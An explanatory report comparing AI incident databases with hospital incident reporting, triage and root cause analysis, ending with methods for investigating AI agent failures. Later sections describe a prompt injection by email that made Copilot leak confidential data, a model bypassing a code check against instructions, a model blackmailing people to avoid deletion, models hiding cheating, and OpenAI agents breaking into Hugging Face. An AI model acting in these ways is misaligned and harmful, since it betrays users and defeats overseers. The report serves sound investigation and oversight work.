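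Even the number of incidents can be unclear. In the Netherlands, authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Editors could not tell when the faulty algorithm came into use or when, if ever, the harm ended. They could defensibly count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. Some harms have no individual victim to count. One entry concerns YouTube's recommendations, which reportedly showed more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result.

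In the most useful remedy Paeth and colleagues describe, annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", copy out the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. Someone with better evidence can then upgrade or withdraw the label. This doesn't supply the missing logs, but it keeps a guess based on a newspaper story from being recorded as an established cause.

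### Two databases, two very different counts

Mengesha and colleagues tested what the databases could reveal about one specific harm. They wanted to know how often chatbots in the United States had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users raised the subject. They searched both databases for 2024 and 2025 and made a separate estimate from other sources:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
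|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD entries after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |

The 77 entries in the OECD monitor contained only three distinct cases. News outlets had covered the same deaths repeatedly as lawsuits progressed, and the software had also included general articles about the problem.

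The human-edited database had a different problem in that its entries varied widely in scope. Of its 12 entries for 2025, six concerned individuals, three described safety tests and three were broad accounts of a pattern. When the researchers had a language model estimate how many instances of harm the entries represented, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the broad accounts accounted for nearly all of the increase.

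The estimates in the last two rows of the table rely mainly on OpenAI's published figures for how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning and how well its models responded. The researchers made the large assumption that other chatbots performed similarly. If it holds, the share of these conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third, while the total number of bad responses rose because many more people were using chatbots. Their statistical model gave only a 59% probability that risk per conversation fell while use rose. Even these estimates would have been impossible with the databases alone, because they contain no information about conversations that went well.

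The researchers did not need the databases for self-driving cars, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. The regulators' records show 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven also rose steeply, so these figures too must be adjusted for use before anyone can draw conclusions about safety.

Incident totals can easily mislead. OECD's *AI Incidents* describes an exponential increase in incidents, while the main page of OECD's incident monitor reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. These can both be true, and neither measures how dangerous AI systems are. For example, a run of product launches would lower the share by adding to AI news, even if no one was any safer.

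Report totals are misleading in hospitals too, but Sari and colleagues could check those reports against patients' notes. No equivalent notes exist for everyone who uses AI, but Mengesha and colleagues can say which incidents are likely to be missing. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that goes viral is more likely to get an entry than a credit-scoring model outside the English-speaking world that penalises people in certain postcodes. The model's victims may be unable to afford to sue, and journalists may never hear of it.

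### Who uses the records

Researchers are the most visible users. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database to see how companies, victims and lawmakers behaved after AI failures. Sidhu and colleagues list several other studies, including one from 2025 in which Rao and colleagues compared the risks developers anticipate with the harms that occur. Mylius had language models suggest possible causes from incident reports. Paeth and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari tried using the database in a classroom to make students aware of AI harms.

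Evidence of use in policy is weaker, and none of the following examples shows a government changing a rule because of the monitor's entries. The claim that policy and research communities use the monitor widely comes from the OECD team that built it. The clearest example is the OECD's own use of press reports as a "reality check" on whether its definitions and reporting framework worked in practice. It later published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, with 29 criteria that countries can adapt to their own laws. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which are getting more coverage. The United Nations' telecommunications agency mentions the monitor in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* as part of a step towards standard reporting worldwide.

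Paeth and colleagues, who run the AI Incident Database, say they have also advised companies and governments that wanted to set up their own incident databases. Their experience of editing may matter more than any particular entry.

Paeth and colleagues do not describe any case in which a developer changed a system because of a database entry. This is weak evidence, since their paper is about editing and they were not looking for such cases. A company that had quietly fixed something after reading the database would have little reason to announce it. But Richards accepts that the database has fallen short of its original mission, which was to prevent repeated failures as aviation databases do. Sidhu and colleagues, citing a 2023 study of incident documentation by Turri and Dzombak, argue more generally that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce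 risk.

### Are repairs the wrong test?

Defenders of these databases can argue that the databases exist to inform research and policy, and that others are responsible for fixing the problems they record. This is a fair defense of the OECD monitor, whose stated purpose from the start was to provide evidence for decisions about policy and regulation.

The defence works less well for the AI Incident Database, whose stated goal is to make similar incidents less likely to recur. Richards justifies it differently, arguing that its entries show what the public expects of companies after a failure and how institutions respond. That seems a real use, and one that newspaper reports suit well, because journalists record apologies, lawsuits and public anger better than software settings. Wei and Heim, however, are unsure whether databases alone can do more for accountability than raise public awareness.

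Even as policy tools, the databases are weakest at showing trends, the information most in demand. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk in companies, government, civil society and research, and surveyed 44, many of them the same people. Respondents wanted to know which harms were increasing, and about 95% said they would use a dashboard of trends if they could trust it. Raw incident totals can't show whether a type of harm is increasing, only that it has happened at least a certain number of times. That is enough to justify a hearing or an investigation, but it gives a regulator little help in choosing between two risks.

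Unlike drug reporting, a database built from news stories will seldom uncover an unnoticed hazard, because a journalist has to notice it first. It could still reveal a pattern across stories that no single journalist saw. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and incidents submitted by people from a range of backgrounds, which might bring in cases that newspapers missed. Regulators can restrict or withdraw a drug, but neither the OECD nor the volunteers behind the AI Incident Database can do that to an AI model.

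Incident database entries are most useful to people at companies that may not have made the same mistake yet, since a company whose chatbot failure is in the news probably knows about it already. The AI Incident Database's Risk Checklists feature lets developers look up incidents involving systems similar to theirs in purpose and design. The feature relies on the Goals, Methods, and Failures labels, which covered about a quarter of the incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. The professionals Mengesha and colleagues consulted in early 2026 mostly said they kept up with incidents through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches instead. At financial firms, compliance teams were sending each other links to news stories.

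## Deciding which reports to investigate

A large hospital receives far more incident reports than its staff can investigate, so it has to choose among them. Hospitals have mostly chosen by how badly the patient was hurt. England has recently told its health service to choose by how much it could learn from an investigation. Companies that run AI systems for millions of people face the same choice with even more reports.

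### What it costs to read everything

In 2009 Robert Wachter, a patient safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, estimated what incident reports cost his own hospital. It received about 20,000 a year, according to The Health Care Blog's *Another Look*. Wachter estimated that each report took 20 minutes to file and that managers, senior ward staff and risk specialists then spent another 60 minutes reading and analysing it. That came to 26,667 hours a year, or $1.6 million at $60 an hour in pay and benefits, not including the cost of any repairs.

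The inputs are guesses. Two years later, in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011), Wachter put the hospital's reports at 15,000 a year, which would lower the cost to $1.2 million. But Wachter also thought staff would have filed at least 100,000 if they had reported everything. By comparison, NASA was receiving about 40,000 a year from all of American commercial aviation.

National totals are much larger. NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* counts 855,535 events that staff recorded in three months, nearly all of them incidents. At Wachter's 80 minutes each, they would take more than 1.1 million hours of work.

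Reading and analysis make up three quarters of Wachter's cost estimate, so a quick first look could save most of it. Suppose one person spends five minutes on each of the 20,000 reports and passes a fifth of them on for the full hour of reading and analysis. The work then takes about 5,700 hours a year instead of 20,000. The hospital loses little if that person picks the right reports to pass on.

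Kaveh Shojania, who directed the University of Toronto's patient safety centre, thinks a hospital's capacity to fix problems limits how many reports are worth investigating even more than reading time does. Fixing a recurring problem such as patient identification requires work across the whole hospital, and Shojania told Wachter that a hospital won't do that 100 times a year, and probably not even 40. Investigations beyond that number mostly produce memos and training sessions. Shojania wants someone knowledgeable to review at least a brief description of each incident within 24 to 48 hours, because after a few months witnesses have forgotten what happened and it can be hard to establish who was caring for the patient. With thousands of reports, the people filing them could choose a category and software could do the first screening.

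### Reading only a sample

Wachter proposed that staff report harmful errors all year, but most other kinds in only one month each, such as medication errors in January and falls in February. Wachter expected this to cut the number of reports by at least half and lose almost nothing of value.

*Mapping the limits of safety reporting systems in health care* (Thomas, Schultz and colleagues, 2011), an Australian study, supports part of this plan. It examined 487 reports from 2004 to 2008 in which staff had mixed up patients, and sorted them into 43 types. One type, giving a medicine to the wrong patient, accounted for about a quarter of the reports. Half of the types had appeared within about the first 66 reports. The researchers concluded that 400 reports were enough to learn what kinds of mix-up occurred, and 200 to learn a good deal. Australian state health systems were receiving between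 30,000 and 100,000 reports a year, on all subjects.

The other half of the types took much longer to turn up. The last one appeared only after about 370 reports, and 22 of the 43 had three examples or fewer. An error that happens three times a year at random has a 77% chance of being missed by a one-month sample like those in Wachter's calendar. So sampling suits falls and common drug errors, but it would miss many of the rare events that reporting systems are best at finding.

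Thomas and colleagues also tried to classify the specific error behind each mix-up, such as a lapse of attention or choosing the wrong rule. Only 52 reports (10.7%) contained enough information to do this. Ordinary reports are probably less informative, because the researchers had excluded any with incomplete main fields. Staff more often recorded how someone caught the mistake, doing so in 59% of the reports.

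Whoever sorts the reports usually can't tell from them what caused an incident and has to judge whether it is worth finding out. More reports of the same quality would add little about causes. Thomas and colleagues propose choosing some reports, at random or by risk, and contacting the people involved for details, much as NASA's analysts do.

### Scoring by severity and likelihood

A common way to make that judgement is a risk matrix. Someone rates how severe the outcome was and how likely the incident is to happen again, often from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two numbers. The highest scores get attention first. A hospital might score three reports like this:

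| Report | Harm done | Likelihood | Score | Score using the worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient falls and bruises a hip | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| A surgeon operates on the wrong knee | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| A patient wears a "do not resuscitate" wristband by mistake, and someone notices in time | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 |

In Shojania's view, how much an incident can teach depends on the errors involved and the defences that should have stopped them, regardless of the harm done. Shojania would put the fall that bruised a hip at the bottom of the list, whereas ranking by harm puts it first and the wristband incident last. Falls are common and a good deal is already known about who is at risk, so investigating another in detail has little point. Surgery on the wrong body part is so rare that each case is valuable.

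Part of the problem is scoring incidents by the harm that actually happened. Thomas and colleagues describe a related method, health care failure mode and effects analysis, that scores potential severity instead. But incident records tend to include only actual harm. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff not to speculate about worse harm that an incident might have caused. This is sensible for statistics, since almost any error could have killed someone if enough else had gone wrong. But actual harm is a bad basis for triage, because near misses rank lowest. For example, a crew narrowly missed the mountain that TWA Flight 514 later hit, and their near miss would have ranked low because it harmed nobody.

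Scoring the worst plausible harm raises the wristband report from 3 to 15, but the fall report still ranks first with 20. The matrix doesn't account for how much the hospital already knows.

There is still a case for investigating serious harm even when the investigation will teach nothing new. Shojania accepts that a hospital can't be seen to ignore a patient it has injured, and thinks some of these investigations are ethically right. The family may want an explanation whether or not the hospital learns from it. But a hospital should not count on such an investigation to prevent the next incident.

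### England drops the severity threshold

England's National Health Service (NHS) sorted incidents by severity until 2023. Under its Serious Incident Framework, hospitals had to investigate incidents that met a national definition, mainly deaths, serious injuries and abuse, and usually had 60 working days to finish. In *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. The trusts with available figures each recorded between 8,000 and 19,000 incidents in a year.

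One interviewee's trust had reported 44 serious pressure ulcers in one year. Each needed its own report, and the same five or six contributory factors often came up. Another interviewee said that staff sometimes missed subtler signs, such as falls on a ward suddenly rising to 30 in a month. Trusts were short of investigators, and managers watched whether reports were finished on time more closely than whether anything had changed. Staff gave these recollections while the NHS was replacing the system, when its faults may have been easier to admit.

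NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolished the "Serious Incident" category and its threshold. Each trust now reviews its incident records, complaints and existing improvement work, agrees with patients' representatives and others which problems matter most, and publishes a plan for the next 12 to 18 months. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022), revised in September 2025, explains how to choose a response:

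- If staff don't understand the contributory factors and little improvement work is under way, the trust looks into the incident. It can hold a full investigation or use something quicker, such as an after action review, in which the staff involved discuss what they expected, what happened and why the two differed.
- If earlier investigations have explained this type of incident and staff are already working on the factors behind it, the trust spends its effort on the improvement. It may simply record the incident and talk to the people affected.
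- If nobody can tell which of these applies, staff first check whether there was a problem in the patient's care.

Trusts have to respond to some incidents. A death that was more likely than not due to problems in care still requires a full investigation. "Never events", which are errors on a national list that hospitals should always be able to prevent, also require a response, but since the 2025 revision the trust can choose a lighter one.

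Under these rules, the trust with 44 pressure ulcers could have investigated the first few and spent the rest of the time on the five or six factors. But a trust could also call a problem well understood because it doesn't want to investigate. To guard against this, NHS England lets a trust skip an investigation only if someone is monitoring whether the fixes work and the board that plans local health services agrees.

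### Fewer investigations, and some disputed deaths

The number of investigations has fallen. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) studied one large mental health trust that completed 28 investigations in the year before the change and seven in a year after it. The study compared the seven new reports with seven picked at random from the old ones. The average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 out of 2. The clearest gains were in involving patients and families and in looking beyond individual mistakes.

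The score should be treated with some caution, because the marking tool gives higher marks to reports that follow the new framework. The number of recommendations also rose from 57 in the old reports to 135 in the new ones, but the share that were of the weakest kind, such as training or updated policies, rose from 82% to 89%.

Surprisingly, the trust still seems to have chosen which incidents to investigate by their severity. All seven incidents it investigated under the new framework were homicides or other non-accidental deaths, whereas the seven older reports included a medication error and a decline in a patient's physical health. Seven cases at one trust can't show what happened across England, and national rules required some of these investigations. But the trust has not yet put near misses ahead of deaths for full investigation, although it may have looked at some near misses in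 quicker ways.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's national investigator, heard similar accounts from more places. Its report, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, is second-hand because it draws on interviews with its own investigators and trainers, who meet hundreds of NHS staff. The interviewees described fewer investigations and a more manageable workload, with after action reviews replacing many of the old reports. They also described staff who were unsure what a proportionate response was and struggled to explain to families why nobody would investigate.

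Coroners, who establish how people died, have been the most visible critics. The law firm Browne Jacobson counted nine coroners' reports between March 2024 and September 2025 that mentioned the framework, and some of them questioned how trusts chose which incidents to investigate. Another firm, Bevan Brittan, quotes the senior coroner for East London, who found that a trust had failed to recognise that a case was worth investigating and feared that more deaths could follow.

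Patient Safety Learning reports that one London trust has resumed root cause analysis, the older method, in parallel for every case that might reach an inquest. This takes up some of the time the framework was supposed to free. HSSIB staff also heard of trusts investigating an incident mainly because the coroner wanted a report.

Nine coroners' reports in 18 months is a small number compared with the millions of incidents recorded in England, but the count is weak evidence of how often trusts overlook something important, because coroners see only deaths, not near misses. Trusts under the old framework also missed incidents that fell below its threshold, and coroners' reports on the new framework don't include those. Measuring how often trusts miss something important would require properly investigating a random sample of the incidents they had recorded but not investigated.

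The Response Study, the national evaluation, ran from May 2022 to May 2026 and set out to examine how the policy worked across the NHS and whether it was fair. *Work Package 3* describes the study's two national surveys, which measured how organisations were putting the framework into practice. The surveys can show whether trusts adopted the new way of choosing incidents to investigate, but not whether they chose the right ones.

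### Matching reports about AI

Many reports about AI repeat what the recipient already knows, as the OECD monitor's entries on chatbots and self-harm did, so grouping them is an obvious first step. The AI Incident Database's editors do this by hand.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that could help match new reports to known incidents. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares a new report with every incident in the database and ranks the closest matches. The researchers used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, trained the software on three quarters of the reports and kept 475 for the test.

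The software included the right incident in its top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports and missed it for about nine. A traditional word-matching method found it for 58.4%. When the software had only the titles instead of the full text, its rate fell to 77.2%. Everything ran on one machine with a consumer graphics card, which even a small volunteer project could afford.

A second test gave a lower figure. The researchers added training reports in date order, as they would arrive in practice. Success rose from 92.1% with 571 reports to 95.3% with 2,855, with a dip to 88.3% in between. At 95.3%, the software fails on about 22 of the 475.

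Live use would probably be harder than either test. Editors may have written some of the incident descriptions from the same reports that the researchers later used to test the software. More importantly, every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. The software always returns a ranked list, and the researchers did not test whether it could recognise a report of something new. This is a small problem when an editor makes the final decision, but it could be serious for a company that automatically closes anything resembling an old report, because the company most needs to see reports of new kinds of failure.

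Similar stories can also have different causes, as some crashes of the same car models did. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss causes the text does not describe. A company should therefore keep every report in a group and have someone reread a few when the group grows quickly.

### What a missed report costs

Grouping reports doesn't show which ones are serious. Language models can read and rate free text, and the OECD uses them this way on news articles, so a company could use one for the screening Shojania had in mind. How well this works depends on two separate error rates.

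Suppose a company receives 100,000 user reports a month, of which 50 describe something serious. Its software flags 95% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Staff then read about 2,050 reports instead of 100,000, and miss two or three serious ones. Overall accuracy is useless for choosing between this software and software that flags nothing, because the first is 98% accurate and the second would be 99.95% accurate. The company needs to know what share of serious reports the software misses.

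It makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid missing serious reports. If each flagged report takes an hour at Wachter's $60, the false alarms cost about $120,000 a month, or roughly $2,500 for every serious report found. When a serious report is missed, the fault continues to do harm until somebody reports it again, and a fault in a widely used model can affect many people in that time.

Misses are also hard to detect. If two or three serious reports are among the 98,000 that the software set aside, a random check of 1,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of finding one. The company would do better to start from faults revealed in other ways, such as by a lawsuit or a news story, and search the discarded reports for earlier warnings. Engineers can then use each miss it finds to test the next version of the software.

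Flaw reports from outside researchers need different treatment. A researcher might show that a certain request gets a model to give dangerous instructions. If nobody has misused it yet, a score based on actual harm would rank the report last. But unlike a hospital, which can't rerun a near miss, the developer's staff can repeat the request the same day, several times if the model's answers vary, and see how often it works.

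Some of these flaws will affect other companies' models too. Shojania argues that hospitals should pool their reports on equipment, because no single hospital can get a manufacturer to redesign a faulty pump. AI developers have a similar reason to report a flaw to competitors whose products may share it.

For the most urgent reports, staff must also decide whether to stop the system while they investigate, as OpenAI had to in June 2026, when it chose not to stop an evaluation. For less urgent reports, a developer can follow England's rule and record new reports of a known fault without investigating each one, provided someone is checking that the fix works. English trusts review their plans every 12 to 18 months, but a developer would have to review its list of well-understood faults whenever it released a new model, because the same complaint might then have a different cause.

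## Finding out why an incident happened

Once staff choose an incident to investigate in full, they have to work out what allowed it to happen. Hospitals have mostly used root cause analysis, a structured investigation of the conditions behind an incident. They took the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Critics say hospital investigators often lack training and independence. AI developers can often rerun an incident, but outsiders can study only what a developer lets them see.

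### The wrong lens, twice

*Root causes and fields of action to address unplanned hospitalisation*, a study of care homes, divides root cause analysis into four steps: collecting data, charting what led to the event, identifying root causes and making recommendations. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case that went through all four. An experienced surgeon at a large hospital put in the wrong artificial lens during a routine cataract operation. Staff soon noticed and safely redid the surgery.

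Investigators start such a case with hospital records, staff rotas and interviews, which vary in reliability. They then chart the events. In this case, an operating department assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the room. The assistant's lens was the wrong one, and the double check failed to catch it. The team named the presence of more than one lens and the failed check as the causes. It recommended a protocol stressing that the surgeon was responsible for selecting the lens, plus training, better documentation and a poster about double checks.

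A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital put the wrong lens into a different patient, but this time the surgeon had picked the lens.

The two causes were probably real, but the investigation could have gone further. In a popular technique called the "five whys", investigators keep asking why until they reach something worth changing. The obvious next questions here were why two people were each fetching a lens and why an existing check had failed. The new protocol gave the choice to one person but didn't make a wrong choice any less likely.

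### What the critics object to

Peerally and colleagues think the term "root cause" is part of the problem because it suggests there is only one. They also think timelines and the five whys encourage investigators to write a simple story when several conditions combined. This seems a little unfair as a criticism of the method itself, because the care home study assumes from the start that several causes add up, and the lens team named two causes.

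The explanation of why teams stop too early is more convincing. Investigators have a deadline and must keep working with the people they interview, so they may settle on a cause that suits everyone and leave out causes the hospital could not fix.

*Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) describes a case in which pressure to blame one person decided the outcome of a hospital's analysis. At the end of a kidney transplant, the surgeon asked for 3,000 units of heparin, which stops blood from clotting, and the anaesthesiologist accidentally gave 30,000. The bleeding destroyed the new kidney. The influential surgeon complained angrily about incompetence, and the chief of anaesthesiology, under pressure from the chief medical officer, decided to dismiss the anaesthesiologist. The hospital's safety officer tried to look for wider causes but found that everyone involved had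 already made up their minds. The analysis blamed the anaesthesiologist, and the hospital did nothing to prevent the same tenfold error from happening again.

An outside investigator would have had less to fear from the surgeon. Some hospitals now ask outside reviewers to look over their findings, but a reviewer who sees only the finished analysis may never learn what the team left out.

Findings also tend to stay where the incident happened. Peerally and Dixon-Woods think that a technological fix for tenfold overdoses might exist but that a single local team is unlikely to find it. Even if one did, other hospitals would keep relying on staff to be careful unless somebody shared the fix with them. A hospital also doesn't control its drug and equipment suppliers, so its investigators tend to recommend something the hospital can do by itself. Peerally and colleagues want health services to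 analyse many incidents together, which might show that a product needs redesigning when no single case would.

Defenders of the method have replied. *Trolling the RCA* (2017), for example, from the weekly column Patient Safety Solutions, insists that root cause analysis "is not dead". The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Peerally and colleagues call the method promising and want specialists to carry it out. There is more doubt about using it for some kinds of incident. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review covering community mental health services, found that root cause analysis was the dominant approach in over 80% of the literature. The review credits the method with giving staff a systematic response that need not feel threatening, but also cites researchers who think it is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide.

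There is little evidence on the results of incident investigations. Peerally and Dixon-Woods cite a study of 302 root cause analyses over eight years, in which events such as surgeons leaving objects inside patients happened again after hospital staff had carried out the recommendations. This finding does not show whether the investigators found the wrong causes or found the right ones and chose weak remedies.

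### Causes of an AI agent's failure

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a similar method for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. They sort the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and stay the same wherever it runs. They include training data, human feedback, training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools).
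- Contextual factors come from a particular task and its surroundings. A customer support agent might give generic advice because a limit on requests sometimes stops it from looking up a customer's orders.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose an action or carry it out. A coding agent that overlooks an existing piece of code and plans a duplicate has failed at the first of these. The label does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

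Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the instructions nor stopped the data from leaving.

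The cognitive error is still unclear. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and followed the hidden instructions anyway. Clearer labelling of outside text would help with the first error but might do nothing for the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information how good the fix was. They would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning, and a record of its defences before and after the patch.

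The framework's main weakness is that it largely leaves out management. An aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite has separate levels for organisational influences and poor supervision, but their own list of causes covers only choices about data, training, instructions and code. An investigator using the framework could find that a filter was missing and never ask who approved the release without one. Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies keep the records needed to find this out, including documented safeguards, lists of accepted risks and how decisions were approved.

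### What a company has to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in every incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

| Kind of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
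| The system | Exact model and system version, settings such as random seeds, links to public documentation | Training and evaluation records, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name, version and what the tool lets the agent do | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

This would fill most of the gaps an engineer finds in a public database entry, but it conflicts with privacy. Complete logs contain whatever users typed, and companies delete them partly for that reason. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic by default kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If a business reports a fault six weeks later, the logs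 may therefore already be gone.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs more study, and store logs for longer where mistakes could be costly, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it depends on somebody recognising the incident before the default period ends. Logs are also harder to follow when several agents work together. Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may not let an investigator trace which agent did what.

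### Running the incident again

With a good enough record of an incident, a developer can rerun the same model in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", describes how this works with the model Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers asked it to add an automatic check to a code library and then save a file. The check found many old errors, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model went against its instructions and bypassed the check without fixing all the errors, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

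The researchers first tested whether the model had misunderstood the task. When they reduced the number of errors, the model bypassed the check less often, as expected if it were avoiding work. When they asked what should be done in that situation, it never answered that the errors should stay. They then looked for signs of a cover-up by letting the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose the narrower review more often after breaking the rules. They concluded that the model was avoiding effort, and found no substantial evidence that it knew its developer would disapprove and went ahead anyway. They admit the last test could have missed a cover-up, because the model might have recognised the test or found the choice confusing.

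The cause of an incident matters because misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers or users intended, can come from confusion or from a model knowingly working against them. If a model deleted monitoring code because it was confused, a rule that blocks deletions until a person approves them may be enough. A model deliberately evading oversight would look for a way round the rule. The essay lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In 86% of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The figure fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals.

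Replaying an incident requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. If the agent used a live website, the site may have changed since. Another language model can imitate the site's missing replies, but then the investigator is studying an approximation of the incident.

The hospital investigator's other main source is an interview with the person involved, which has no good equivalent for an AI model. A model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a task, is very useful when it reveals false assumptions or an explicit plan to cheat, but it does not always reflect what produced the final action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the bad behaviour. A developer that trains away alarming reasoning may therefore destroy evidence that its own investigators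 will need.

Causes in training are even harder to find, because they may be spread over millions of examples and several separate decisions. After an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT's model excessively flattering, OpenAI thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem together. Replaying conversations can show how often a model flatters people, and under what conditions. Finding out which part of the training was responsible requires training versions of the model without the suspected parts, which can be very expensive for a large model.

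### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, called for companies to track such behaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. The investigators would ask how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

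It was soon running a narrower one. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and on 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms, which fell well short of METR's proposal:

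| Access METR had called for | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a part, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Automated searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
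| Retraining without parts of the data | None, for the same reason |

The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered. The team could ask what the agents did and what reasoning they gave, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. So the inquiry could describe the incident in detail but was not a root cause analysis.

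OpenAI was also generous within those limits. The original plan was for two days. OpenAI had picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps in that set, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much broader one. Each return visit led the team to expand and revise its report significantly. A less helpful company could have left the team with its first, poorer account.

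Replaying an incident with the model involved is the most useful experiment an AI investigator has. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers had no access either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution after it had attacked another company, but it prevents a replay at least until OpenAI decides to unlock the model under controlled conditions.

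The team also depended on OpenAI's technology to read the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) long, so the researchers had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, do most of the analysis. These agents produced over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in one early draft and invented differences between two datasets. The researchers checked what they could, but say they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Using another developer's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its confidential transcripts.

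METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. METR could publish the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, whereas the private version had over 100. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

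METR also faced a subtler pressure because it needed future invitations. The team knew that its report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and admits that this affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It still stands by its conclusions. An organisation that publishes such an admission is probably trying hard to be fair, but anyone who needs a company's permission to investigate would face the same pressure.

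OpenAI's own investigation was broader. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also examined why its safeguards had failed and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking, among other things, whether it had restricted the two organisations' access to information.

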